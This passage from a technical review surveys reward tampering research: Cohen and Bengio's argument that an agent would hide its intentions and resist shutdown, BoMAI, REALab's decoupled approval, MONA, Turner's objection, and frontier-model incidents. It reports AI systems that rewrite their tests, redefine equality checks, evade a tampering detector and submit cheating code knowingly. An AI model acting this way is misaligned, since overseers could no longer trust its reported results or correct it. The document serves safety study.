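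Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent would have a strong reason to preserve itself, because people who noticed the tampering might switch it off. It would also have a reason to hide its intentions until it could stop people from doing so.

The guarding formula shows how this could work. Let $\gamma = 0.99$, let honest work earn 0.6 a step, and suppose that an agent that tampers now would lose everything with probability 0.01 per step. Honest work is worth 60 and immediate tampering about 50, so the agent works. Now suppose it expects to reduce the risk to 0.001 over the next 50 steps without losing any reward. Working until then and tampering afterwards is worth about 79. During those 50 steps, its owners would see the same behavior as from an agent that never meant to tamper.

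Bengio and colleagues go further and call tampering the one correct way to generalise from past rewards. The argument about the box does not support this. If two models fit the past rewards equally well, those rewards do not make either model correct, and the agent's choice depends on its initial bias and on what else it knows or can test. Bengio and colleagues also call the assumptions under which tampering is optimal "mild", although Cohen's own examples include agents that do not meet all of them.

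### Foreseeing tampering and not wanting it

A capable agent might understand all of this and still leave the camera alone. A person can refuse a drug they expect to feel better than anything else in their life, because taking it would replace their current aims. An agent that has learned to care about the number on the box could refuse to cover the camera for the same reason. Alex Turner has argued more generally that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it want reward.

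Cohen answers that to do well at the unfamiliar video games, an agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. On this view, it makes no difference whether one describes the agent as seeking reward or seeking success. Where an objector might say that a chess agent "just wants to win at chess", Cohen would say that it has an enormous bias towards the distal model.

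This shows that a versatile agent must learn from the score, but not that it must count a falsified score as a success. People also learn new games by watching the score, and most already know that editing it is not winning. In Cohen's terms, that knowledge is another bias towards the distal model. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong this bias will be in capable agents, which the argument about the box does not establish.

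The interviewers also raised the example of evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness without making most of them care about it. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can only test behaviour in real lives. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train on imagined situations. For instance, it could have adapted behaviour to sperm banks before any existed.

### Which remedies break the argument

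Cohen is fairly comfortable with myopic agents, which maximise only their next few rewards. With five steps left, the formula for testing requires $q$ to exceed 37.5%, and the agent gains almost nothing by guarding a register for such a short time. But the designers also have to protect whatever ends the period. An agent that cares about the next hour's reward might be able to break the clock within an hour and a half and keep the hour from ending. A safe horizon therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to break the clock, which may be much less than the time needed to take over the world.

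A risk-averse agent avoids the test for a different reason. Cohen's pessimistic agent keeps several models that fit its experience and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward. In the example with a one-step test, the distal model predicts that the agent will lose 0.6 and gain nothing, so the agent keeps working. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act, and over time it learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. This protection lasts only while the agent still considers the distal model plausible.

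Cohen's preferred remedy is imitation. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, so it has no reward to seize, and no person has ever taken over the world. Cohen notes that some safety researchers disagree. Cohen's 2025 paper with Bengio is also more cautious about imitation, because people deceive others and try to preserve themselves, and a system that imitates them may do the same. It could also exceed human abilities by combining what many people know and running many copies of itself. Quantilisation lies between imitation and maximisation, and Cohen warns that it can turn into plain maximisation if the imitator is too unsure of what a person would do.

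In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches people act, infers their goal and then pursues it. The ambiguity remains, because the agent learns of those actions through a machine that records them. The people may have acted to bring about something good in the world, or to make the machine record human-like actions. An agent that believed the second explanation would take over the machine to keep such records coming. Cohen allows that an agent may find this explanation less plausible from the start than the proximal model of a reward.

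### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines myopia with physical containment. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

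The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, although it learns from all earlier episodes. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all of that episode's reward, so power in the outside world would be useless to it. The design therefore makes false the premise that the agent could secure its reward by taking control of the world.

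The agent still has to learn that outside events don't matter, and the same ambiguity remains. Its reward might be the number the operator types or the number the computer stores, and both hypotheses fit the agent's experience as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the agent believed its reward was the stored number, it might persuade the operator to do something after leaving that would later change that number.

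Cohen and colleagues deal with this by choosing the agent's starting beliefs. They give each world-model a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model may use to calculate what happens during an episode. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory. If rewards depend only on the room, a model can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. If the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world, the model has to simulate that world during the episode, which takes more memory. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of ten billion.

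The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while relying on the mentor less and less.

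The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs that did well on a public set of test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. The safety theorem guarantees nothing about early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about a world it never sees directly, but they don't prove this. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

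The agent can also influence the operator, and it gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. The online post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists Paul Christiano's version of this objection among its prize-winning comments. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such deception by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They consider blackmail more serious, since the agent could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room.

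## Storing the reward in movable blocks, and learning from separate queries

BoMAI's safety proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent. REALab, a 3D simulator that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, drops that assumption. Its reward register is made of blocks on the floor, which the agent can push around. REALab has no protected channel for reward, so any feedback has to reach the agent through objects in the simulated world.

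### A register made of two blocks

The register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them is the number it holds. To store a number $v$, the simulator moves only the offset block, placing it at distance $v$ from the spot $x_0$ where the base block originally stood. To read the register, it measures the distance between the blocks as they are now:

$$\text{write: } x_{\text{offset}} = x_0 + v \qquad\qquad \text{read: } x_{\text{offset}} - x_{\text{base}}$$

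If the agent pushes the offset block, the next reading is wrong, but the next write puts the block back in the right place. If the agent pushes the base block, nothing puts it back, so every later reading is wrong by the same amount. Suppose the agent pushes one of the blocks 10 units away from the other, just before the first reading:

| Step | True reward | Reading after pushing the offset block | Reading after pushing the base block |
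|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Pushing the offset block is therefore like overwriting an ordinary register, and pushing the base block is like changing the reward function.

### The corrupt feedback decision process

The formal model behind REALab is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. It adds queries and corruption to an ordinary decision process. At each step $t$:

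1. The agent is in state $S_t$. It takes an action $A_t$ and sends a query $K_t$.
2. The user answers with feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The action moves the environment to a new state $S_{t+1}$.
4. The corruption function $c$ takes the new state, the query and the user's answer, and returns $\tilde D_{t+1}$, the feedback that reaches the agent.

The corruption depends on the new state, so an action can corrupt the feedback the agent receives about that same action. Under the secure feedback assumption, $c$ would always return $D_{t+1}$ unchanged.

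The model separates evaluation from feedback. The task designer supplies the true reward $r$, which the agent may never see, and the agent designer chooses the feedback function $\delta$ and the learning algorithm. If the agent designer sets $\delta = r$ and the agent always asks about the action it takes, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a corruptible reward. In REALab, $c$ follows from the physics of the blocks, so nobody has to write it down.

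This model also lets researchers measure tampering as the difference between the number the feedback function wrote and the number the agent read. If nobody disturbs the blocks, the difference is zero apart from small errors in the simulated physics.

### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a learning algorithm for this setting. Its feedback is approval, a score for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent therefore only has to maximise the next score, with $\gamma = 0$.

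Myopia alone does not prevent tampering that raises the reward immediately. To prevent this, the agent could describe each action to a person and wait for a score before acting. The score would arrive before the action could affect it, but the person would have to score every step as the agent works.

Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait. In state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. It takes the first action, $a$, and asks about the second, $k$. When it reads the possibly corrupt answer $\tilde d$, it changes only the probability of the action it asked about:

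$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is the standard policy-gradient update, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its score. If $k$ always equaled $a$, the algorithm would be an ordinary policy gradient that learns from approval.

The proof assumes that corruption shifts all answers equally. In each state $s'$ that an action can lead to, the reading is the true approval plus some number $c_{s'}$, which can be as large as one likes but must be the same whatever the agent asked about. The expected update is then

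$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of the query. The second factor of that product is zero:

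$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The corruption therefore cancels, and the expected update is the same as with secure feedback. The earlier theorem on decoupled feedback allowed any error in the readings from corrupt states but limited how many states could be corrupt, whereas here every state may be corrupt but the form of the corruption is restricted.

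### An example with two actions

Suppose the supervisor approves of work at 1 and of tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever the agent reads next. There are four possible combinations:

| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary agent always asks about the action it takes, so it sees only the first and last rows. It learns that tampering is worth 10 and work is worth 1.

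A decoupled agent sees all four rows. If it tampers with probability $p$, its readings average $1 + 10p$ for work and $10p$ for tampering, so the difference is exactly 1 however often it tampers. For a policy with a single parameter that trades work against tampering, the expected update towards work is $p(1-p)$ times this difference. At $p = 1/2$, the expected update is 0.25 for the decoupled agent and −2.25 for the ordinary agent.

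The corruption cancels only on average. At $p = 1/2$, individual updates range from −5 to 5.5, and their spread is about 15 times as large as it would be without corruption, so the agent would need roughly 220 times as many samples to estimate the direction equally well. The noise shrinks as the agent tampers less.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also built a version of Q-learning that queries one action and takes another. It fails on this example with the usual learning rate, even though the query cannot affect the corruption.

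This happens because the action the agent asks about gradually becomes correlated with whether the readings are corrupted, so the agent compares the value of tampering in corrupt periods with the value of work in uncorrupted ones. While its estimate for tampering is higher, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so most of its readings about tampering include the extra 10. Its rare questions about work also get inflated answers, near 11, and the estimate for work slowly climbs. Once it exceeds the estimate for tampering, the agent switches to work. The readings then drop to about 1, the estimate for work falls sharply, and the agent goes back to tampering.

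The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of asking the question, so each answer to a rarely asked question changes its estimate more. The two estimates then receive the same expected share of the corruption at each step. The policy gradient doesn't need this correction because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ already includes the division.

With the correction, the difference between any two estimates provably converges to the difference in true approval, so the agent ranks the actions correctly. Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which it preferred work on more than 80% of steps:

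| Algorithm | Runs that favoured work |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, asks about the action taken | 0% |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 15% |
| Decoupled Q-learning, corrected | 98% |
| Policy gradient, asks about the action taken | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |

The uncorrected version succeeded when its starting estimates made tampering unlikely. The decoupled policy gradient sometimes started with a policy so likely to tamper that it never explored enough to recover.

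A larger test used 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states, four actions and corruption larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's true return in all of them, while the ordinary policy gradient did so in 35%.

### Apples behind a door

REALab's main experiment is a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

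The experiments compared neural-network agents that received feedback through the blocks with agents that received it securely. For the approval agents, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the secure true reward, and its feedback included no deliberate penalty for tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
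| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, corrected Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | **6%** | **13.7** |
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent collected almost no apples, but its observed returns were about 300 times those of the agent with secure reward. Once the standard agent has moved the base block, it gets a bonus on every step, so it also has a reason to leave the large apple alone and keep the episode going.

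Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic approval. Agents trained with myopic approval but without decoupling gathered apples as intended until they came across a block, threw it to get a high reading, and then went back to the apples. They did not go looking for blocks. Decoupling cut tampering by a further half to two thirds. With the policy gradient, it lowered the tampering rate to that of the agent with secure reward, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident. The policy gradient's return changed by 0.3, well within the variation between training runs.

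The approval agents also had an advantage over the standard one because their supervisor had learned the task from the secure reward. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from good advice delivered through a corruptible register, but not that anyone could get such advice without a secure reward somewhere.

The tampering detector was a second neural network, trained on labelled examples. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was not used in its training. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident. The agent eventually learned to circle between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. An accurate detector can therefore stop working when an agent trains against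 it. The same detector did help when the reward was secure, reducing accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

Decoupling made little difference on a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The supervisor in this task had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent.

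Imitation fared worse with movable blocks. An agent that copies a demonstrator reads the number of each demonstrated action from the register, so a constant shift turns one action into another. With secure feedback, two imitation agents each earned 14.0 on Unlock Door. When they read the demonstrations from the blocks, one earned about half as much and the other about a quarter as much.

### Corruption that depends on the question

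Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption of equal shifts too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own scores. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful, and so get higher approval only for persuading.

Suppose that, in the two-action example, tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, readings about work average 1 and readings about tampering average $10p$, so work leads by $1 - 10p$. An agent that starts out tampering less than 10% of the time still learns to work, but one that starts above 10% learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues expect that decoupling could often succeed without the strict assumption, as long as actions that violate it are rare enough during training.

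A register stuck at its maximum also breaks the assumption, but less seriously. If tampering fixed the next reading at 10 regardless of the question, the lead for work would be $1-p$. The update would still be in the right direction, but an agent that always tampered would learn nothing.

### What the supervisor has to know

The proof concerns only approval, and an agent that maximises approval does the task well only if the supervisor can predict which actions lead to good results. A person could hardly do this for a robot's individual motor commands, but might for instructions such as "go to the kitchen". Such larger actions make approval easier to give, but they also make it easier for a single action to include tampering, and decoupling matters most in that case.

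Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent may not take, without seeing the results. The REALab agents also trained for about 100 million steps, and people could not answer that many queries.

Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering but gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering. If the supervisor approves of an action that happens to corrupt the register, the agent will take it. The theory also assumes a separate estimate or probability for each state, so it does not show how a neural network would behave in situations that were not in its training.

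### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the myopia and the far-sighted approval but do without the separate query. An agent trained with myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a \bigl[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to give this opinion without seeing what the action leads to.

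In a causal influence diagram of this setup, no path runs from the present action to the agent's objective through any later state or reward, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to control the present reward and approval. A can-collecting robot trained with MONA would not spend five unrewarded steps opening its casing unless the overseer approved, but it would tamper with its register if a single action could do so and immediately raise the reading. Decoupled approval is meant for this second case. It could be combined with MONA only in part, because an agent can ask for an opinion about an action it does not take but can't collect that action's immediate reward.

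Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on sensor tampering in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both. The designers score the second box at −1, so delivering both gives a true reward of 0 before the step penalties.

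Blocking the camera pays only later, and an agent that looked one step ahead never learned to do it. Agents with longer horizons did. The same contrast appeared with neural networks, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the published data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and delivers both boxes | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
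| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked when the network started out always blocking the camera. The network unlearned this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA must therefore have removed the incentive to block the camera, rather than just kept the agent from discovering that it could.

The approval in these tests came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well and left the camera alone. In practice a designer would have to guess that horizon without knowing how many steps the tampering takes.

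### Approval that depends on results

A tempting way to produce approval is to let a fixed copy of the agent finish the task, then score the agent's action by the result. Farquhar and colleagues call this conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the agent's own later choices don't affect the score. They tried it with a language model that summarises loan applications and then accepts or rejects each one from its summary alone.

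In the artificial training data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, whereas finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and to use that tone to decide. MONA prevented this when only the monitor scored the summary. When the score came from a fixed copy's decision, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy also responded to tone.

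The overseer must therefore judge whether a plan looks good without considering how it turned out, which limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an expert's own estimate of future reward, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37" in a 2016 Go match, a winning move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking.

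The overseer in Camera Dropbox was a calculation, but a real overseer would have to be a person or a trained model. Heath therefore replaced the calculation with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would do the task as intended and the other whether it would cheat. The approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera with both boxes delivered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

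That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero is little evidence of safety. The second classifier also needs examples of cheating to learn from, which loses one of MONA's main advantages, that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick.

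## Whether trained systems find the tampering policy

The theorems about tampering describe optimal policies, which training may never reach. REALab's standard agents learned to tamper, but their reward register was on the floor, where a wandering agent was bound to bump into it.

### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents probably won't make reward their main aim. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a network directly without building a model of the environment. In these methods, reward is a number in an update rule, where it strengthens whatever computations led the network to act as it did. The rule doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim for it.

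Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, which were about rubbish. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself, since training never strengthened any plan to reach it. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

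Turner argues that training selects for seeking reward no more strongly than for seeking anything else that always accompanied it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a policy that heads for red things scores as well as one that seeks reward. Cohen and colleagues found the same ambiguity between the number on the box and the number in the camera's picture. They stress that experience cannot rule out the reward-seeking explanation, while Turner stresses that training does not favour it. Both points can be true, and the outcome would then depend on the agent's initial biases and on what it happens to try.

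Q-learning is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and Turner points out that a real agent that explored like this would soon destroy itself.

Some arithmetic shows how much exploration matters. Suppose honest work earns 0.6, tampering earns 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter tampers with probability $p$. The expected policy-gradient update towards tampering is

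$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(1-0.6)$$

which vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, a policy that tampers on 1% of attempts needs about 1,250 attempts to double that rate. Now suppose tampering takes ten particular moves in a row, and the agent picks each move at random from four. Then $p$ starts at about one in a million, and doubling it takes about 12 million attempts.

A rare false reward can still teach an agent to tamper if the reward is large enough. In the same example, one accidental reading of 200 would raise the probability of tampering from one in a million to 99.8%. PPO limits the size of each update, so the same change would take more than one such accident. Turner accepts that an agent that hits its reward button early in training may learn to hit it again, and advises keeping the button away until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

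### What each side concedes

Turner's claim does not cover every possible agent. In the essay, Turner says AIXI explicitly maximises reward and expects it to wirehead, but doubts that any real training method approaches AIXI. Turner has since accepted the same conclusion for systems that get most of their power from an explicit search for reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible moves and favours those with the best predicted result, so some critics say it optimises reward. Turner denies that the system as a whole optimises reward.

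In return, critics concede that in the simplest case a trained system learns an action and does not follow the reward. Suppose a small network is trained with REINFORCE to choose between two buttons, and only the left one gives reward. It learns to press left. If someone then swaps the rewards, it keeps pressing left.

The result changes if the network has a memory, receives a record of its recent rewards, and is trained while the button that gives reward changes from time to time. After a change, the network presses the old button a few times and then switches to the new one, even if its weights are frozen. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a network that follows reward. Knowing which algorithm trained a system is not enough to tell whether it seeks reward, because the tasks and what the network can observe also matter.

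The objection is also weaker for language models. Their pretraining data covers rewards, graders and test files, so a plan to fool the grader may have a noticeable probability when reinforcement learning begins. In the example above, starting at 1% instead of one in a million makes the first doubling ten thousand times faster. In 2025 Turner added a note to the essay conceding that the essay had overlooked this effect of pretraining, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

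A network can also tamper without seeking reward, if training strengthened tampering as a habit. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" more narrowly, as an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. Many experiments show that a system tampers but not whether it meets this definition.

### A grade in every answer

Africa and Ting removed the exploration problem by making the model's grade for itself part of every answer. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE. The researchers compared three arrangements:

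- **Control:** an outside score sets the reward, and the model gives no grade.
- **Honest:** the model grades its answer, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- **Self-grade:** the model's grade is the reward.

The last two used identical prompts, so a difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward.

In summarisation, the self-grading models' reward rose to about 0.95 while their accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Accuracy here means overlap with a reference summary, so even a decent summary can score low. The self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, but the models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on the reward. Control over the reward therefore explains only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap, and ordinary overconfidence explains the rest.

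On film reviews, which have clear right answers, the self-grading models overrated themselves by only about 0.20. Models whose grades did not count showed almost no inflation on film reviews or arithmetic. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always stop a model from doing the task.

The researchers supplied the incentive and the ability to tamper. Their results don't show that either model understood that the grade it gave was its reward, because REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whenever the model happens to give one. This mechanism is compatible with Turner's account and shows that a harmful habit can form without any reward-seeking.

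### When random behaviour already tampers

Metoyer's agents could also tamper easily, since one of their seven actions reset their needs, and almost none of them learned the key-and-door task. In a second task, the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. None of 20 runs learned this task with the reset action, and all 20 did without it.

In the key-and-door task, these agents' behaviour was close to random, so it doesn't clearly show that they found the tampering policy. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, can be at most 1.95 with seven actions. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. An agent choosing at random would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on a median of 6%, 10%, 19% and 27% of steps in the four settings, so in two of them they pressed it less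 often than chance.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which should keep its needs low and earn most of the available reward for relieving them. It seldom reaches the goal, and the frequent small rewards may drown out the rare large one. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs learned the key-and-door task from the task reward alone. All 20 learned it when the reward for relieving needs was added, but only 1 did when the reset action was added as well.

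Agents learned the task in every run with a penalty of 1 per press, as they did with a penalty of 0.1. At 0.1, only 7 of the 20 agents still averaged at least one press per episode. Metoyer had predicted that about 17 would keep pressing and only 3 would learn the task.

Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses before running the experiments, and that prediction was one of the 9 that failed. Another failed hypothesis was that many agents would partly learn the task before losing it. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned it. A third was that a formula could predict when agents without a reset would keep dropping and picking up the key for its reward. In the second task, no agent kept doing this.

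These failures suggest that nobody understands the mechanism well enough to predict what penalty would work elsewhere. Metoyer also did not vary the PPO setting that encourages random actions, which matters most for agents whose behavior is this close to random.

### Language models on small grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text that a language model can read. One of them, Tomato Watering, tests input tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The researchers tested four models without further training, over 100 episodes of at most 50 steps each:

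| Model | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Three of the four models collected more observed than true reward, which Çağatan and Zhao attribute to exploiting the observation channel. But even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available observed reward, so none of them had found a policy close to the optimal tampering policy. The prompts gave the grid and the possible actions but not the task or the reward, so a model could also have used the bucket without knowing its effect.

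Good scores can be accidental too. In another grid, an agent should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to pick up.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the grids. The four did not include Tomato Watering, so this part of the study tests gaming but not falsified inputs. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but gets a reward for each arrow tile it crosses in the right direction. The 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over one tile. Their observed reward settled at about 22 and their true reward near 0, although complete laps would have earned about 50 on both measures.

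The loop was therefore a poor policy even by the reward the models trained on. They took the first easy source of reward and never sampled a complete lap. Training can miss a tampering policy that requires a long sequence of unrewarded steps for the same reason.

Several standard remedies did not help. On a grid with an unsafe shortcut, the researchers gave credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes, showed the model more of its history, and added a prompt that encouraged exploration. With the prompt, the model still settled on the shortcut, only later. They also rewarded randomness in the model's choice of words, but a small bonus changed almost nothing, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

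### Models that alter their tests

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration with language models. According to Metoyer's summary, models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests this more directly by letting a model edit its evaluator during reinforcement learning. The model rewrites the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. This shows that training can reinforce reward-function tampering when the model can edit the function, but it doesn't show how often real training allows such edits. The paper also notes that restricting a model's permissions would usually be simpler than the remedy it studies.

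Evidence about frontier models comes mostly from tests of finished systems. One of the most detailed accounts is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on a report by Anthropic, describes further cases in its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, audited how models solve a programming benchmark. *Tmax* (2026) examines a small model after reinforcement learning. The cases differ in whether the model changed the scoring process or left it alone and exploited a weak test:

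| Model | What it did | Scoring process |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (METR) | Disabled the synchronisation that timing depends on, so its program seemed almost instantaneous | Altered: false input |
| o3 (METR) | Redefined equality so that every comparison with the right answer came out true | Altered: scoring function |
| o3 (METR) | Replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success | Altered: scoring function |
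| Mythos Preview (*Reward Hacking*) | In two cases, made the scoring system always return perfect scores | Altered |
| Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor) | Retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions | Intact: leaked answers |
| Tmax-9B (*Tmax*) | Read a secret key that it was supposed to recover by breaking a cipher | Intact: weak restrictions |

In all three o3 cases, the model changed how the scorer measured, compared or evaluated the answer, rather than overwriting a stored score. In the timing case, it also exploited a leak by finding the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returning it.

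Leaked answers can raise scores substantially without any tampering. When Cursor sealed the history of earlier code changes and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Securing the scoring function would not have prevented the inflated scores, because the function was working as intended.

METR points out that the models received no reward for their scores on its tests. The cases are therefore not direct examples of training finding a tampering policy. METR takes them as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and kept doing so on similar tasks. Cheating learned this way can persist even when it brings no reward. Tmax-9B wrote that its solution to the cipher task cheated and needed fixing, then submitted it anyway and scored zero.

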